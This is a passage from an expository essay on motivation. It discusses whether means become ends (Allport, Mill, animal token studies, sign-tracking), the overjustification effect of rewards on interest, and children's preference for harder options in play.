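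He argues mostly from everyday examples. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A reluctant mother at first looks after her baby because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child, and stands by him even after he becomes a criminal and a drain on her savings.

Allport also listed experiments, but these are weaker evidence for his view because habits that last for days or weeks may just be fading slowly. Rats kept taking a long route to food after they had learned a shorter one, but only "for a time". Molluscs kept up their tidal rhythm of burrowing for several days after leaving the beach. A researcher irritated rats' ears with a sticky solution, and a month after the experiment began the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although their ears looked normal under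 a microscope. Allport conceded that nobody knew whether this habit was permanent.

### Mill on money and virtue

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had already described the miser's case in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is valuable only for what it buys. But because people so constantly associate money with getting what they want, some come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it can exceed their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their other desires decline. Mill thought the love of virtue has a similar history. People first want virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, but they may come to love it even when it brings them nothing else.

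Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to explain the miser. He argued that money, once someone loves it for itself, stops being a means to happiness and becomes a part of it. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore saw this as an attempt to escape a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill had admitted that people desire money and virtue for themselves, yet he argued that only pleasure is desirable because people desire nothing else. Calling money a part of happiness does not obviously help, because Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. If Mill replied that the miser takes pleasure in having money, it would be unclear whether the miser wants the money or the pleasure, as it was with the lunchtime basketball player.

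Mill also thought that people may keep doing something from habit after they stop wanting it, or want something only because they are used to pursuing it. In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport similarly distinguished perseverative from propriate autonomy. Perseverative autonomy covers addictions, routines and rhythms that keep themselves going. Propriate autonomy covers interests and values that a person has made part of their sense of who they are. An alcoholic whose craving returns every three weeks and a craftsman who cannot do careless work may both have lost their original purpose, but there is a much stronger case that the craftsman has gained a new final end.

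### Four explanations of the sailor's longing

The sailor's story does not by itself show that a means has become an end. The banker may still want the sea as a means, because he worries about losing his money and thinks of sailing as a living he could go back to. The value the sea had for him as a living may still be fading. Or the sea may now serve a different end, such as getting away from the bank. He wants the sea for itself only if none of these fully explains his desire.

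The American psychologist David McClelland proposed the second explanation in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942). When a response stops bringing food, an animal gradually gives it up, a process called extinction. Extinction takes longer if the food came only occasionally. Rewards in ordinary life are also irregular, so past rewards alone could sustain a motive for a long time.

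The learning rule from the delivery game illustrates how the motive could fade. Suppose a voyage has a learned value of 0.9, all of it due to the wages, and each unpaid voyage corrects that value by a tenth of the error. After 10 unpaid voyages the value is about 0.31, and after 50 it is below 0.01. If the voyage also gives a reward of 0.3 of its own, its value starts at 1.2 and levels off at 0.3 instead of approaching zero, though the two motives may look alike for a while.

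This calculation exposes a weakness in Allport's example. The sailor's estimate falls only when he goes to sea and gets nothing for it. If he becomes a banker and stays ashore, he never has that experience, so his estimate could remain at 0.9 for life. The miser is a better case in this respect because he handles money every day. But his money can still buy things, so it is harder to be sure that the link between means and end is broken.

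| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The link is not really cut | The wanting stops once the person is convinced that the means no longer leads to the old end |
| The old worth is fading | The wanting weakens with each unrewarded occasion until nothing is left |
| The means now serves a different end | The wanting stops when something else satisfies the new end |
| The means has become a final end | The wanting levels off above zero and survives the other tests |

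The third test is fair only if researchers name the suspected new end in advance, since a critic can always suggest another.

### Tokens, coins and levers

Chimpanzees can learn to work for a kind of money. In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), John Wolfe described teaching chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that dispensed grapes. They then worked to earn chips, even when they had to wait before spending them, but learned to pass over brass tokens that bought nothing. When one colour bought food and another bought water, hungry animals tended to take the food colour and thirsty ones the water colour. John Cowles reported in *Food-Tokens as Incentives for Learning by Chimpanzees* (1937) that chimpanzees could also learn new tasks with tokens as their only immediate reward. These results fit transmission well, because the chimpanzees valued the tokens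 for what they bought.

The animal trainers Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, had much less success with a raccoon, which they rewarded with food for putting coins in a metal box. With one coin, the raccoon rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. With two, it rubbed them together for up to several minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, although it brought no food. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began, after weeks or months, to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough to eat.

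The raccoon looks like a miser, and fading cannot explain why its behaviour grew stronger without reward. Breland and Breland thought that the learned behaviour had drifted towards the animals' feeding instincts, not that the raccoon had come to love coins. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove a crayfish's shell, and pigs root for theirs. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse. If they had wanted to handle the coins for reasons unrelated to food, greater hunger should have hurried them to the box. The coins seem to have triggered food-getting behaviour even when it got them no food. These are trainers' reports rather than controlled experiments, but they show why an animal's refusal to part with a token is poor evidence that the token has become a final end.

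Rats provide a more controlled test. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 of them with a lever that came out for 8 seconds before sugar water arrived elsewhere in the box, whatever the rats did. While they waited, some tended to approach the lever (sign-tracking) and others mostly went to where the sugar would arrive (goal-tracking). The researchers then let half the rats drink sugar water in their home cages and made them ill afterwards. Many of these rats later refused to drink any. When the lever next appeared, with no sugar following it, they visited the sugar's usual place less than before, but their interest in the lever did not fall.

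So transmission held for one response and seemed to fail for the other. But like the banker, the rats had not met the lever between losing their taste for sugar and taking the test. The main comparison also used only the first ten trials, so the lever may have kept an old value that would later fade. Other laboratories have found the same resistance, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study contests it. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* also points out that sign-tracking depends on the animal's bodily needs, so the lever's value may still depend on hunger even if it doesn't depend on this particular reward.

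The individual differences also appear in the brain. Flagel and colleagues, in *A Selective Role for Dopamine in Stimulus-Reward Learning* (2011), found that in rats bred to sign-track, the brief dopamine response moved from the food to the cue as the animals learned. In goal-trackers it stayed with the food, although they too had learned what the cue meant. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026), a review, sees this as a challenge to the idea that dopamine carries only a prediction error, because if it did, the response should have moved in both groups. Blocking dopamine also prevents rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. On this reading, dopamine makes a cue attractive rather than merely informative, more so in some rats than in others.

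The object and the food also influence the rats' behavior. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* notes that sign-tracking is more likely with an object the animal can handle, such as a lever, and goal-tracking is more likely when the food is tastier. How well transmission describes a rat may therefore depend on the task as well as on the rat.

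### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why money motivates people so strongly when it has no biological use in itself. In their tool theory, people want money only for what it gets them, as transmission requires. In their drug theory, money acts somewhat like a psychoactive drug, imitating a natural incentive without providing its biological benefit. After reviewing research on money, they conclude that the tool theory cannot account for everything people do with money, but the two theories together can. They suggest that money exploits instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

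If they are right, the miser resembles the raccoon, because a motive he already had has become attached to money. Money is then closer to serving a different end than to becoming a final one. This should be testable, since a miser who hoards because of an instinct for playing with objects should get more satisfaction from coins than from an equal sum in a bank account. But the theory is loose enough to fit many results. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a published comment, objects that the distinction between tools and drugs is too coarse to reveal much about money, since it is ambiguous even when applied to food and sex.

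### When an activity and its goal fuse

More recently, the psychologists Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity comes to feel like an end when it fuses with its goal in a person's mind. Fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, have few links to anything else, and resemble each other, and when the goal follows quickly.

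Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* reviews the experiments. In one, expecting payment immediately rather than a month later made people enjoy reading a book extract more, which made them more willing to keep reading in their free time. In a study at a gym, people who chose the weight-lifting exercise they most enjoyed did about 50% more repetitions than people who chose the one they thought most effective. In another study, people ate almost 50% more baby carrots when asked to choose the tastier-looking of two identical bags than when asked to choose the healthier-looking one.

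The gym and carrot studies show that enjoyment makes people persist, but that enjoyment need not have come from the activity's usefulness. The reading study is closer to Allport's cases, because an activity that people began for money kept some appeal when money no longer depended on it. Even so, the effect may have lasted only minutes.

Fusion is also not quite the same as wanting something for itself. Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a gambler who finds pulling a slot machine's lever exciting because it is so closely tied to winning. If the machine stopped paying out, most gamblers would presumably lose interest eventually. Their excitement would then have been transmission over a very short delay. Fusion theory can explain why a means feels like an end, but testing whether it has become one requires removing the original end.

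In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about their New Year's resolutions roughly every four months for a year. People rated their resolutions as more useful and important (6.27 out of 7 on average) than enjoyable (5.41). Yet enjoyment predicted how well they kept to a resolution by the next survey, and importance did not.

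Allport wrote of students who take a subject because it is compulsory and end up absorbed in it for life. If that were typical, sticking to a resolution should have made people enjoy it more later. The relationship was slightly positive but not statistically significant (standardised coefficients of 0.043 and 0.037). Finding a resolution useful also didn't lead people to enjoy it more by the next survey, as Mill's idea of association might suggest it would. Only 577 people answered the final survey, and four months may be too short an interval. Some people may also have grown to love their resolution while others grew sick of it. But the change Allport described seems slower or less common than his examples imply.

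### A name or an explanation?

In *A Critique of G. W. Allport's Theory of Motivation* (1940), the American philosopher Peter Bertocci objected that functional autonomy describes the phenomenon without explaining it. Saying that the banker's longing for the sea has become independent of its origins does little to explain why he still feels it.

McDougall had raised a related objection in 1920 to an earlier version of the idea. If a means can acquire a driving force of its own, skills should motivate people more the more they practise them. But adults are very good at walking, talking and dressing, and usually do these things for some other purpose. In his 1937 paper, Allport answered that only unfinished skills have this force. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner is eager to drive a car, but the eagerness goes once the skill is automatic. Interests such as science and art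 can last a lifetime because nobody ever finishes with them.

This makes the theory easier to test, since it implies that a motive should weaken with mastery. The theory fits the scholar and the craftsman better than the sailor, who may not want to become a better sailor. Allport admitted in a footnote that some people go on enjoying walks and conversation for their own sake.

By 1961 Allport had a fuller account of where propriate autonomy comes from. He thought that people have energy to spare, and that they want to master things and to fit their motives into a coherent sense of self. This partly answers Bertocci's objection, but if the craftsman works carefully in order to feel competent, then his careful work serves a new end and isn't autonomous.

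A better reply is that functional autonomy is a claim that we cannot infer what sustains a motive now from what started it, and it doesn't have to explain what does. The claim can be true whether the cause is habit, association, or an instinct that the old purpose happened to awaken, and the cause can differ from case to case.

### What becomes of transmission

The evidence that means become final ends is weaker than Allport believed. The animals' persistence may have been fading or tied to hunger, and most of the human cases are anecdotes. Still, it is hard to believe that every devoted parent who began reluctantly is still acting from fear of the neighbours. If even some of these cases are real, transmission fails as a law of development, because people can come to want for itself something they first wanted as a means. Transmission may still hold at any given moment. Once the banker wants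 the sea for itself, it is no longer just a means, so he can go on valuing it after he stops needing the wages.

Termination is easier to defend, because the banker's chain of purposes now ends at the sea. The idea that people have only a few final ends is harder to defend. Allport thought adult motives were endlessly varied, and if any means can become an end, a person's list of final ends may grow throughout life. Mill could keep happiness as the only item on the list by counting money and virtue as parts of it, but that does not help to predict which of them a particular person will come to love. Someone who knew what the young mother in Allport's example wanted before her son was born might have expected her to abandon him once he turned to crime.

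## Rewarding nursery-school children for drawing

Suppose a child likes drawing, and an adult offers an award for it. If an act is worth the sum of everything it brings, the offer should make drawing more attractive while it lasts, and ending the offer should leave the child's original liking unchanged. Likewise, in the earlier exercise example, the value that came from enjoyment remained when exercise no longer led to health.

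A child who learns by trial and error should also return to that original liking after enough unrewarded drawings. Psychologists who studied conditioning expected the same pattern. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) says that by 1971 hundreds of studies had established that rewards make a behaviour more likely while they last, and that the behaviour eventually returns to its old level after they end. If interest fell *below* its old level, simple addition would be wrong.

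### The Good Player award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett looked for such a fall in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They first put felt-tipped pens and paper in a nursery school's classrooms during free play, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded that 102 of the 139 children used them. The researchers wanted children who already liked drawing, because only their interest could fall, and 55 of the 102 took part.

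The researchers assigned the children at random to three groups. Each child went to another room and drew for a few minutes. Children in the expected-award group first saw a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, and agreed to draw in order to win one. Those in the unexpected-award group received the same certificate after they finished drawing, but hadn't been told about it beforehand. The remaining children neither expected nor received an award.

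One to two weeks later, the pens and paper were back in the classrooms, with no award on offer, and the observers again watched from behind the mirror. Children who had drawn for the certificate now spent about 9% of their free play drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those whose certificate had come as a surprise. The children who had expected the award had lost interest since the first observations, while the other two groups showed no significant change.

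The unexpected-award group shows that the certificate itself did not reduce interest in drawing, either by distracting the children or by making pens without prizes seem dull. These children took home the same certificate after the same amount of drawing, and they liked drawing as much as before. They differed from the children who expected the award only in having no award in mind while they drew. Equal drawing time also rules out satiation, the possibility that one group had tired of the pens.

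Disappointment is harder to rule out as an explanation. Children who had agreed to draw for a certificate had learned that drawing could earn one, and may have been disappointed when drawing in the classroom did not. The children given a surprise certificate could have learned this too, but nobody had offered them one beforehand. Each group also had fewer than 20 children, so the percentages are rough.

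Lepper, Greene and Nisbett called the result overjustification because the children already had a sufficient reason to draw, and the certificate added an unnecessary one.

### A dollar a puzzle

Two years earlier, in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), the American psychologist Edward Deci had reported a similar effect in students. *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, describes his three experiments. In the first, 24 students came to three sessions, at least a day apart, and worked on a puzzle, fitting blocks together to match pictures. In the middle of each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do as they pleased, and did not know that someone was timing them. In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the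 third, the experimenter told them that the money had run out.

The paid students spent much less time on the puzzle in the final break than in the first. The unpaid students' time also fell, but by less, and the difference between the two declines was only marginally significant. Deci had also measured interest in the middle of an experimental session, when students may still have felt that they ought to perform. The nursery-school experiment avoided this weakness by testing the children at least a week after the reward, back in their own classroom, with no experimenter to please.

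Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks and another team earned nothing extra. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable. With only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could also be mistaken for an effect of money. In the third experiment, he used praise instead of money. Students who received praise stayed interested in the puzzle, while the interest of the others declined.

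Ryan co-founded the theory that grew out of this work, yet he and his colleagues admit that a paper with such small samples and shaky findings would very likely not be published today. Deci's later experiments were somewhat better designed. In one, students were paid just for turning up. As with the unexpected certificate, the reward was not the reason for doing the task, and interest did not drop.

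### Why interest might fall

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett based their explanation on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, from their behavior and its circumstances. A child who remembers drawing to win a certificate may conclude that the certificate was the reason for drawing. Drawing then seems less worth doing when pens are available but no certificate is offered. People may explain many of their choices this way, but in this case the explanation would also affect what they do next.

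Deci's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, is based on needs rather than inferences. He and Ryan argue that people need to feel that they are the source of their own actions (autonomy) and that they are good at what they do (competence). An activity is enjoyable partly because it satisfies these needs. Depending on how people understand a reward, it can make them feel controlled, which spoils the enjoyment, or show them that they are doing well, which adds to it.

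A third explanation, the contrast account, is that an activity without a reward seems poor beside the same activity with one, much as a good hotel may disappoint a guest who has just left a better one. This explanation doesn't depend on self-knowledge or autonomy. Goswami (2016), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, adds that if disappointment causes the loss of interest, the loss should be temporary, because people adjust. Warning people that the reward will end should also prevent it. The other two explanations imply that the loss lasts, at least until something new changes the person's mind.

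These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict that the rewarded children will draw less. The best evidence for the autonomy account comes from two studies, described by Deci and colleagues, that compared praise that pressured people with praise that only informed them. In one, some participants heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", while others were told only their scores and that these were well above average. In both studies, people who received the pressuring praise showed less interest afterwards. Contrast cannot easily explain this, since both groups received praise and then stopped receiving it.

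Evidence for a need for autonomy also comes from situations where nobody offers a reward. In an experiment that Ryan and colleagues report, children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could choose which kind to eat. This gives defenders of the hierarchy view some independent reason to count autonomy among people's ends.

The self-perception account has difficulty explaining how toddlers respond to rewards. Ryan and colleagues also describe a study by Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in which children averaging 20 months old helped an adult who had dropped something or could not reach it. They tried to help nearly 90% of the time. Some then received a cube that worked a jingling toy each time they helped, some received praise, and some got no response. When rewards were no longer offered, the children who had earned cubes helped less than the others. It is hard to believe that a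 child of that age reasons, "I must have been doing it for the cubes". Feeling controlled requires less reasoning than that, and feeling disappointed requires even less.

Fusion theory, which Kruglanski and colleagues proposed to explain why some means feel like ends, offers another explanation. On this theory, a reward links the activity to another goal and so weakens its link to the original one. If so, a reward should do less damage when it resembles the activity. *The Effects of Reward Proximity and Choice of Reward*, a dissertation on rewards for reading, fits this idea. Pupils who had received a token were less motivated to read afterwards than pupils who had received nothing, and it mattered whether the reward was a token or a book. Letting pupils choose their reward made no apparent difference, which counts slightly against the autonomy account.

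### The dispute over size

By the 1990s there were about a hundred experiments, and psychologists disagreed about how to interpret them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled them in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They replied to their critics in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), maintaining that the only negative effect occurs under a highly restricted set of conditions that are easy to avoid.

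Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of 128 studies. They sorted rewards by what a person had to do to get them. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the average scores of the rewarded and unrewarded groups, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The table gives their results for what people did when free to choose.

| Reward | What earns it | What cognitive evaluation theory implies | Effect (*d*) |
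|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-contingent | Working on the task | Feels controlling and says little about competence | −0.40 |
| Completion-contingent | Finishing the task | Feels more controlling, with some sign of competence | −0.36 |
| Performance-contingent | Doing the task well | Feels most controlling, but can be a clear sign of competence | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | Praise for the work | Mainly a sign of competence | +0.33 |

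If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means the average rewarded person did less of the activity than about 66% of unrewarded people. That is a moderate effect, much smaller than the halving in the nursery school. It may be an overestimate, since many of the studies were small and journals tend to prefer positive results. Tangible rewards tended to have a larger negative effect on children than on college students.

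Rewards affected people's self-reported interest less than their behavior. The effect on self-reported interest was only −0.15 for engagement-contingent rewards and −0.17 for completion-contingent rewards. If rewards worked mainly by convincing people that they did not like the task, one might expect the larger effect to be on their reports. Perhaps people are poor judges of their own interest, or perhaps some stopped for reasons unrelated to liking the task.

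According to the theory, a performance-contingent reward reduces interest by controlling people and increases it by signalling that they are competent, so the theory could be made to fit either result afterwards. The results for praise and unexpected rewards are stronger evidence for the theory because it predicts their direction more clearly.

In their reply, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) found that rewards increase interest in dull tasks and that praise increases interest in enjoyable ones. When rewards depended on how well people did, interest either rose or did not differ from that of an unrewarded group. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, thought this new analysis seemed to repeat the errors of the earlier ones.

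This argument matters much more to teachers deciding whether to hand out stickers than to a theory of motivation. Cameron and colleagues did find a negative effect when the task is interesting and the reward is tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. A promised certificate for drawing fits that description. The two sides agree about the kind of case in which simple addition fails. They disagree about how often such cases occur and whether they include rewards for good performance.

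### Ten choices later

A single measurement after a reward ends cannot show whether a loss of interest lasts. Goswami points out that the laboratory studies of adults had looked only at what people did immediately afterwards. He and Oleg Urminsky therefore tracked people over a series of choices in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017).

Online participants made 30 choices between a short maths problem and an entertaining video advertisement. Each problem was to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, and each option took up to 30 seconds. The first eight choices measured how much people liked the maths without any bonus. Over the next ten, half the participants could earn a few cents for each correct answer. The last twelve again had no bonus. The paid group knew in advance that the offer covered only the middle round, which should have limited disappointment.

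In the first study, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88% of the time while they were being paid, compared with 61% in the unpaid group. On the first choice after payment ended, 53% of the paid group chose maths, compared with 72% of the unpaid group. That choice alone would have looked like the familiar loss of interest, but over all twelve of the final choices the two groups hardly differed, at 66% and 65%.

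Goswami then pooled ten studies with 1,098 participants. He modelled the drop as shrinking in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of choices since the payments stopped, so that a quarter of it remains by the fourth choice. The drop was clear, and the results held when he assumed other rates of recovery. Over the whole final round, though, the paid group's preference for maths rose slightly relative to the unpaid group's. At the end, the paid group also said they found the task a little more interesting than the unpaid group did.

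An average like this could hide a minority whose interest never recovered. Goswami found that, after adjusting for changes in the unpaid group, people with a sharp initial drop were no less likely than others to show a long-term rise.

Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people were taking a break because they felt entitled to some leisure after working harder than usual for the money. People then returned to their normal balance of maths and videos. Larger rewards and easier problems both made the drop smaller. The effect of larger rewards is hard for the older explanations to account for, because they predict that a larger reward will reduce interest further, either by feeling more controlling or by providing a more convincing reason for having done the task.

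If they are right, the maths was worth as much as before, but rest was temporarily worth more. This result is consistent with values adding together. A value equation can easily account for it, just as it can when someone who likes apples has just eaten three and doesn't want another.

However, a wish for a break cannot explain the nursery-school result. The children had drawn for only a few minutes, they had at least a week to recover, and those who received an unexpected certificate had drawn for just as long without losing interest. Researchers have probably been using one name for both a brief rest after paid effort and a change in an activity's appeal. Studies that measure behaviour straight after the reward cannot distinguish the two.

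Goswami's participants may also have had less intrinsic motivation to lose than the children. They had signed up for paid work on an online marketplace and received $1.75, so they were already acting partly for money. They could also rediscover within minutes that the maths was fun. If the children had few chances to use the pens before the second observation, they were more like Allport's banker, who stays ashore and so never corrects his estimate of the sea. The 1973 experiment doesn't show whether their interest would have recovered after a few more drawings.

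### The brain and the longer run

Murayama and colleagues (2010) looked for signs of this loss of interest in brain activity, in an experiment that Ryan and colleagues describe. Participants played an enjoyable stopwatch game in a scanner. One group expected money for each success, while the other received a comparable sum that they had not expected. In a second session, everyone knew that success would earn nothing. The group that had played for money now showed less activity in the striatum and midbrain, which respond to rewards, and in part of the right prefrontal cortex. This group also spent less of their free time on the game. Participants with lower activity in these regions tended to play less in their free time.

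The comparison group had also received money, so money alone cannot explain the difference, and brain and behaviour changed together. But the study does not distinguish between the possible explanations. The striatum also responds to prediction errors, so a success that used to bring money and now brings none might produce a weaker response even if the person likes the game as much as before.

Studies outside the laboratory have often found no loss of interest. Goswami lists several that measured behaviour days, weeks or months after an incentive ended, and found either no long-term effect or a modest increase. Some of the incentives were for giving up smoking or doing well at school. These results are a weak test of overjustification, because few people give up smoking because they enjoy it. Both sides in the dispute over the meta-analyses accept that a reward does little harm when people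 had no interest in the activity to begin with.

Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, try to reconcile the findings by considering when a reward arrives. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has little reason to find it interesting. A reward can get them started, and as they learn more, they notice new questions, see why the subject matters and get better at it, until learning becomes rewarding in itself. A conspicuous reward after that point may draw attention away from the learning and disrupt it. On this account, stickers could encourage a child who has never drawn but discourage one who already draws every day.

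Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for the part of this account in which rewards help. One study they cite found that people who were offered a bonus for a task expected to enjoy it less but actually enjoyed it more. Another study found the opposite. If the first result is right, people do infer from a reward that they will enjoy the task less, as self-perception theory suggests, but doing the task can correct that inference. According to self-determination theory, the broader theory that includes cognitive evaluation theory, motivation by reward can never turn into intrinsic motivation. Bardach and Murayama think it can, which would provide a mechanism for Allport's functional autonomy.

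Newer evidence on taking rewards away also leaves it unclear whether pay does more harm than points. Bardach and Murayama cite work by Bitter and colleagues (2022), who combined two studies and found that removing pay significantly reduced intrinsic motivation, while removing points and other game-like features did not. However, the difference between the two effects was not itself significant.

Bardach and Murayama also argue that pay and enjoyment are less separate than the experiments make them seem, since the same brain network, particularly the ventral striatum, responds to both. This suggests that people can weigh one against the other, as they do when choosing between a dull job that pays well and a pleasant one that pays less. But the two may not simply add up, because money could count in full while reducing how much enjoyment contributes.

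### What simple addition leaves out

The value equation treats the reward of drawing, r(drawing), as a fixed number. In the nursery school, it seems to have depended on why the children thought they were drawing. Promising them a certificate made drawing less attractive to them for at least a week, even though the pens and paper were the same. The evidence for this effect in children is moderately good, but the evidence for a lasting loss in adults is considerably weaker.

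Someone who believes that rewards add up could say that drawing for fun and drawing for a certificate are two different activities, each with its own fixed reward. This would save the equation, but we could not use it alone to predict what a child will do the next time pens are available. We would also need to know which of the two activities the child takes drawing to be.

Cognitive evaluation theory offers a defence that fits the hierarchy view better. If children enjoy drawing partly because it lets them act on their own initiative, then drawing is partly a means to autonomy. A promised reward weakens that link, so the worth of drawing falls, as transmission implies. Stability also holds, because the children want autonomy as much as before. On this account, drawing looked like a final end but was partly a means, and the children could hardly have explained this to an interviewer.

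If self-perception is the right explanation, the result is stronger evidence against stability. In that case, drawing was a final end for the child, and a few minutes of drawing for a certificate reduced its weight, even though drawing in the classroom had the same consequences as before. The result is compatible with termination under either explanation, because the children who had drawn for the certificate still spent about 9% of their free play drawing when there was no award to win.

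## Children who take the harder path in play

The nursery-school children who drew during free play were not trying to get anything by drawing. Other kinds of play have a goal, but the players make it harder to reach than it needs to be. This is a problem for transmission, which implies that a person with two ways of reaching the same end should choose the one that takes less effort. Suppose a pencil is worth 1 to a child, and the effort of getting it subtracts 0.1 if she takes it from a cup and 0.4 if she jumps for it. Taking it from the cup then has a net value of 0.9, and jumping has a net value of 0.6. A child who jumps anyway must be getting something else from the jump.

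### Pencils on a vine

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave 38 children aged four and five a choice of this kind. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk, beside a wall with a picture of a vine. More pencils hung from the vine at three heights. The children could easily reach the lowest, but had to stretch for the next and jump for the highest. In a second room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots and tape that began at the door.

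Each child did one task as a favour and the other as play. For the favour, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to help by getting them. For play, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested a game of trying to get them. The researchers counted taking any pencil from the wall as the harder choice, and in the sticker room they counted any detour or awkward way of moving, such as hopping.

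| Task | Took the harder option when helping | Took the harder option when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Both together | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The combined difference is large and statistically significant, but the difference for pencils alone is not (p = 0.10). Some of the wall pencils were also within easy reach, so a child who took one hadn't necessarily made the task much harder. Perhaps picking a pencil off a vine is more appealing than taking one from a cup, which would explain why seven helpers did it too. The stickers are better evidence, because every helper walked straight to the box. On the first task alone, 14 of 19 players took the harder option, compared with 2 of 19 helpers, so the children were not merely reacting to the contrast between two instructions.

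The players took the harder option carefully. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who did not go directly to the stickers kept to the spiral. Six children went round it twice and one walked it backwards. Another went round five times, and at one point took the stickers, put them back in the box and set off again. It is hard to see that child as wanting the stickers and choosing a poor way to get them.

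Helpers may have hurried because an adult was waiting, so Chu and Schulz ran another experiment in which the children could use what they found. Each child had to find either a ball to roll down a ramp or the button that played music for a dancing puppet. The ball might be in a single drawer or in one of twelve, and the button might be on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. It made sense to try the smaller set of drawers or buttons first. Afterwards, the child played hide-and-seek with the other materials and chose where to play. Of 40 four- and five-year-olds, 9 tried the larger set first when they needed the ball or button, and 24 chose the larger set for hide-and-seek. In a repeat with 40 new children, the numbers were 10 and 30.

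Chance would produce about 20, so it could explain the 24 but not easily the 30. Children may also have avoided the single drawer because hide-and-seek with only one place to look is barely a game. Before the search began, the experimenter asked the children which place would be easier if they really wanted to find the target. Of the 54 who had chosen the larger place for the game, 36 correctly named the smaller one. The other 18 may not have known they were choosing the harder task. Three-year-olds tended to choose the larger place whether or not they were playing, and most of them could not say which was easier, so their choices are not evidence of a deliberate preference for difficulty.

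### Efficient pursuit of a chosen goal

Chu and Schulz call the children conditionally rational, meaning that they act efficiently given the effort and rewards they have set for themselves. An adult had chosen the pencils and stickers as targets, so the children mainly chose the handicap. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, extend the idea to goals that people make up entirely, including foolish and unachievable ones. They argue that such goals are useful because they structure thinking. Someone trying to cross a room without touching the floor can tell good plans from bad ones, and may come up with ideas they would not have found by looking for information.

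The problem with this idea is that almost any action is an efficient way to do that same action. Going round a spiral five times to fetch stickers is inefficient, unless going round five times is itself part of the goal. The claim has some content in these experiments because the researchers laid the path in advance, and the people who checked whether children strayed from it did not know the hypothesis. In freer play, researchers would have to find out the child's goal before watching the child pursue it. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that the children may have followed extra rules that observers could not see, and suggest asking children about their plans.

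### The mountaineer who refuses a lift

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On his account, a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. The children on the spiral fit this definition fairly well, because only a rule kept them from walking straight across the carpet, and the rule gave them something to do.

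Suits distinguished the plain goal of golf, having the ball in the hole, from winning, which requires getting it there within the rules. This distinction gives the hierarchy view a simple defence. Suppose a mountaineer on her way to a summit refuses a helicopter ride. If she wanted only to be at the top, she would be turning down the easier means. But she may want to have *climbed* to the top, and the helicopter cannot give her that. Transmission then still holds, because the climb is the only means to what she wants.

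The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), accepts that some people play in order to win but argues that others take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, whereas people usually struggle because they want the goal. His best evidence comes from silly party games such as Twister, in which players get tangled up and fall over. The falling is the fun part, but only if everyone is really trying to stay up. The players therefore have to want to win while the game lasts, even though winning isn't why they started playing.

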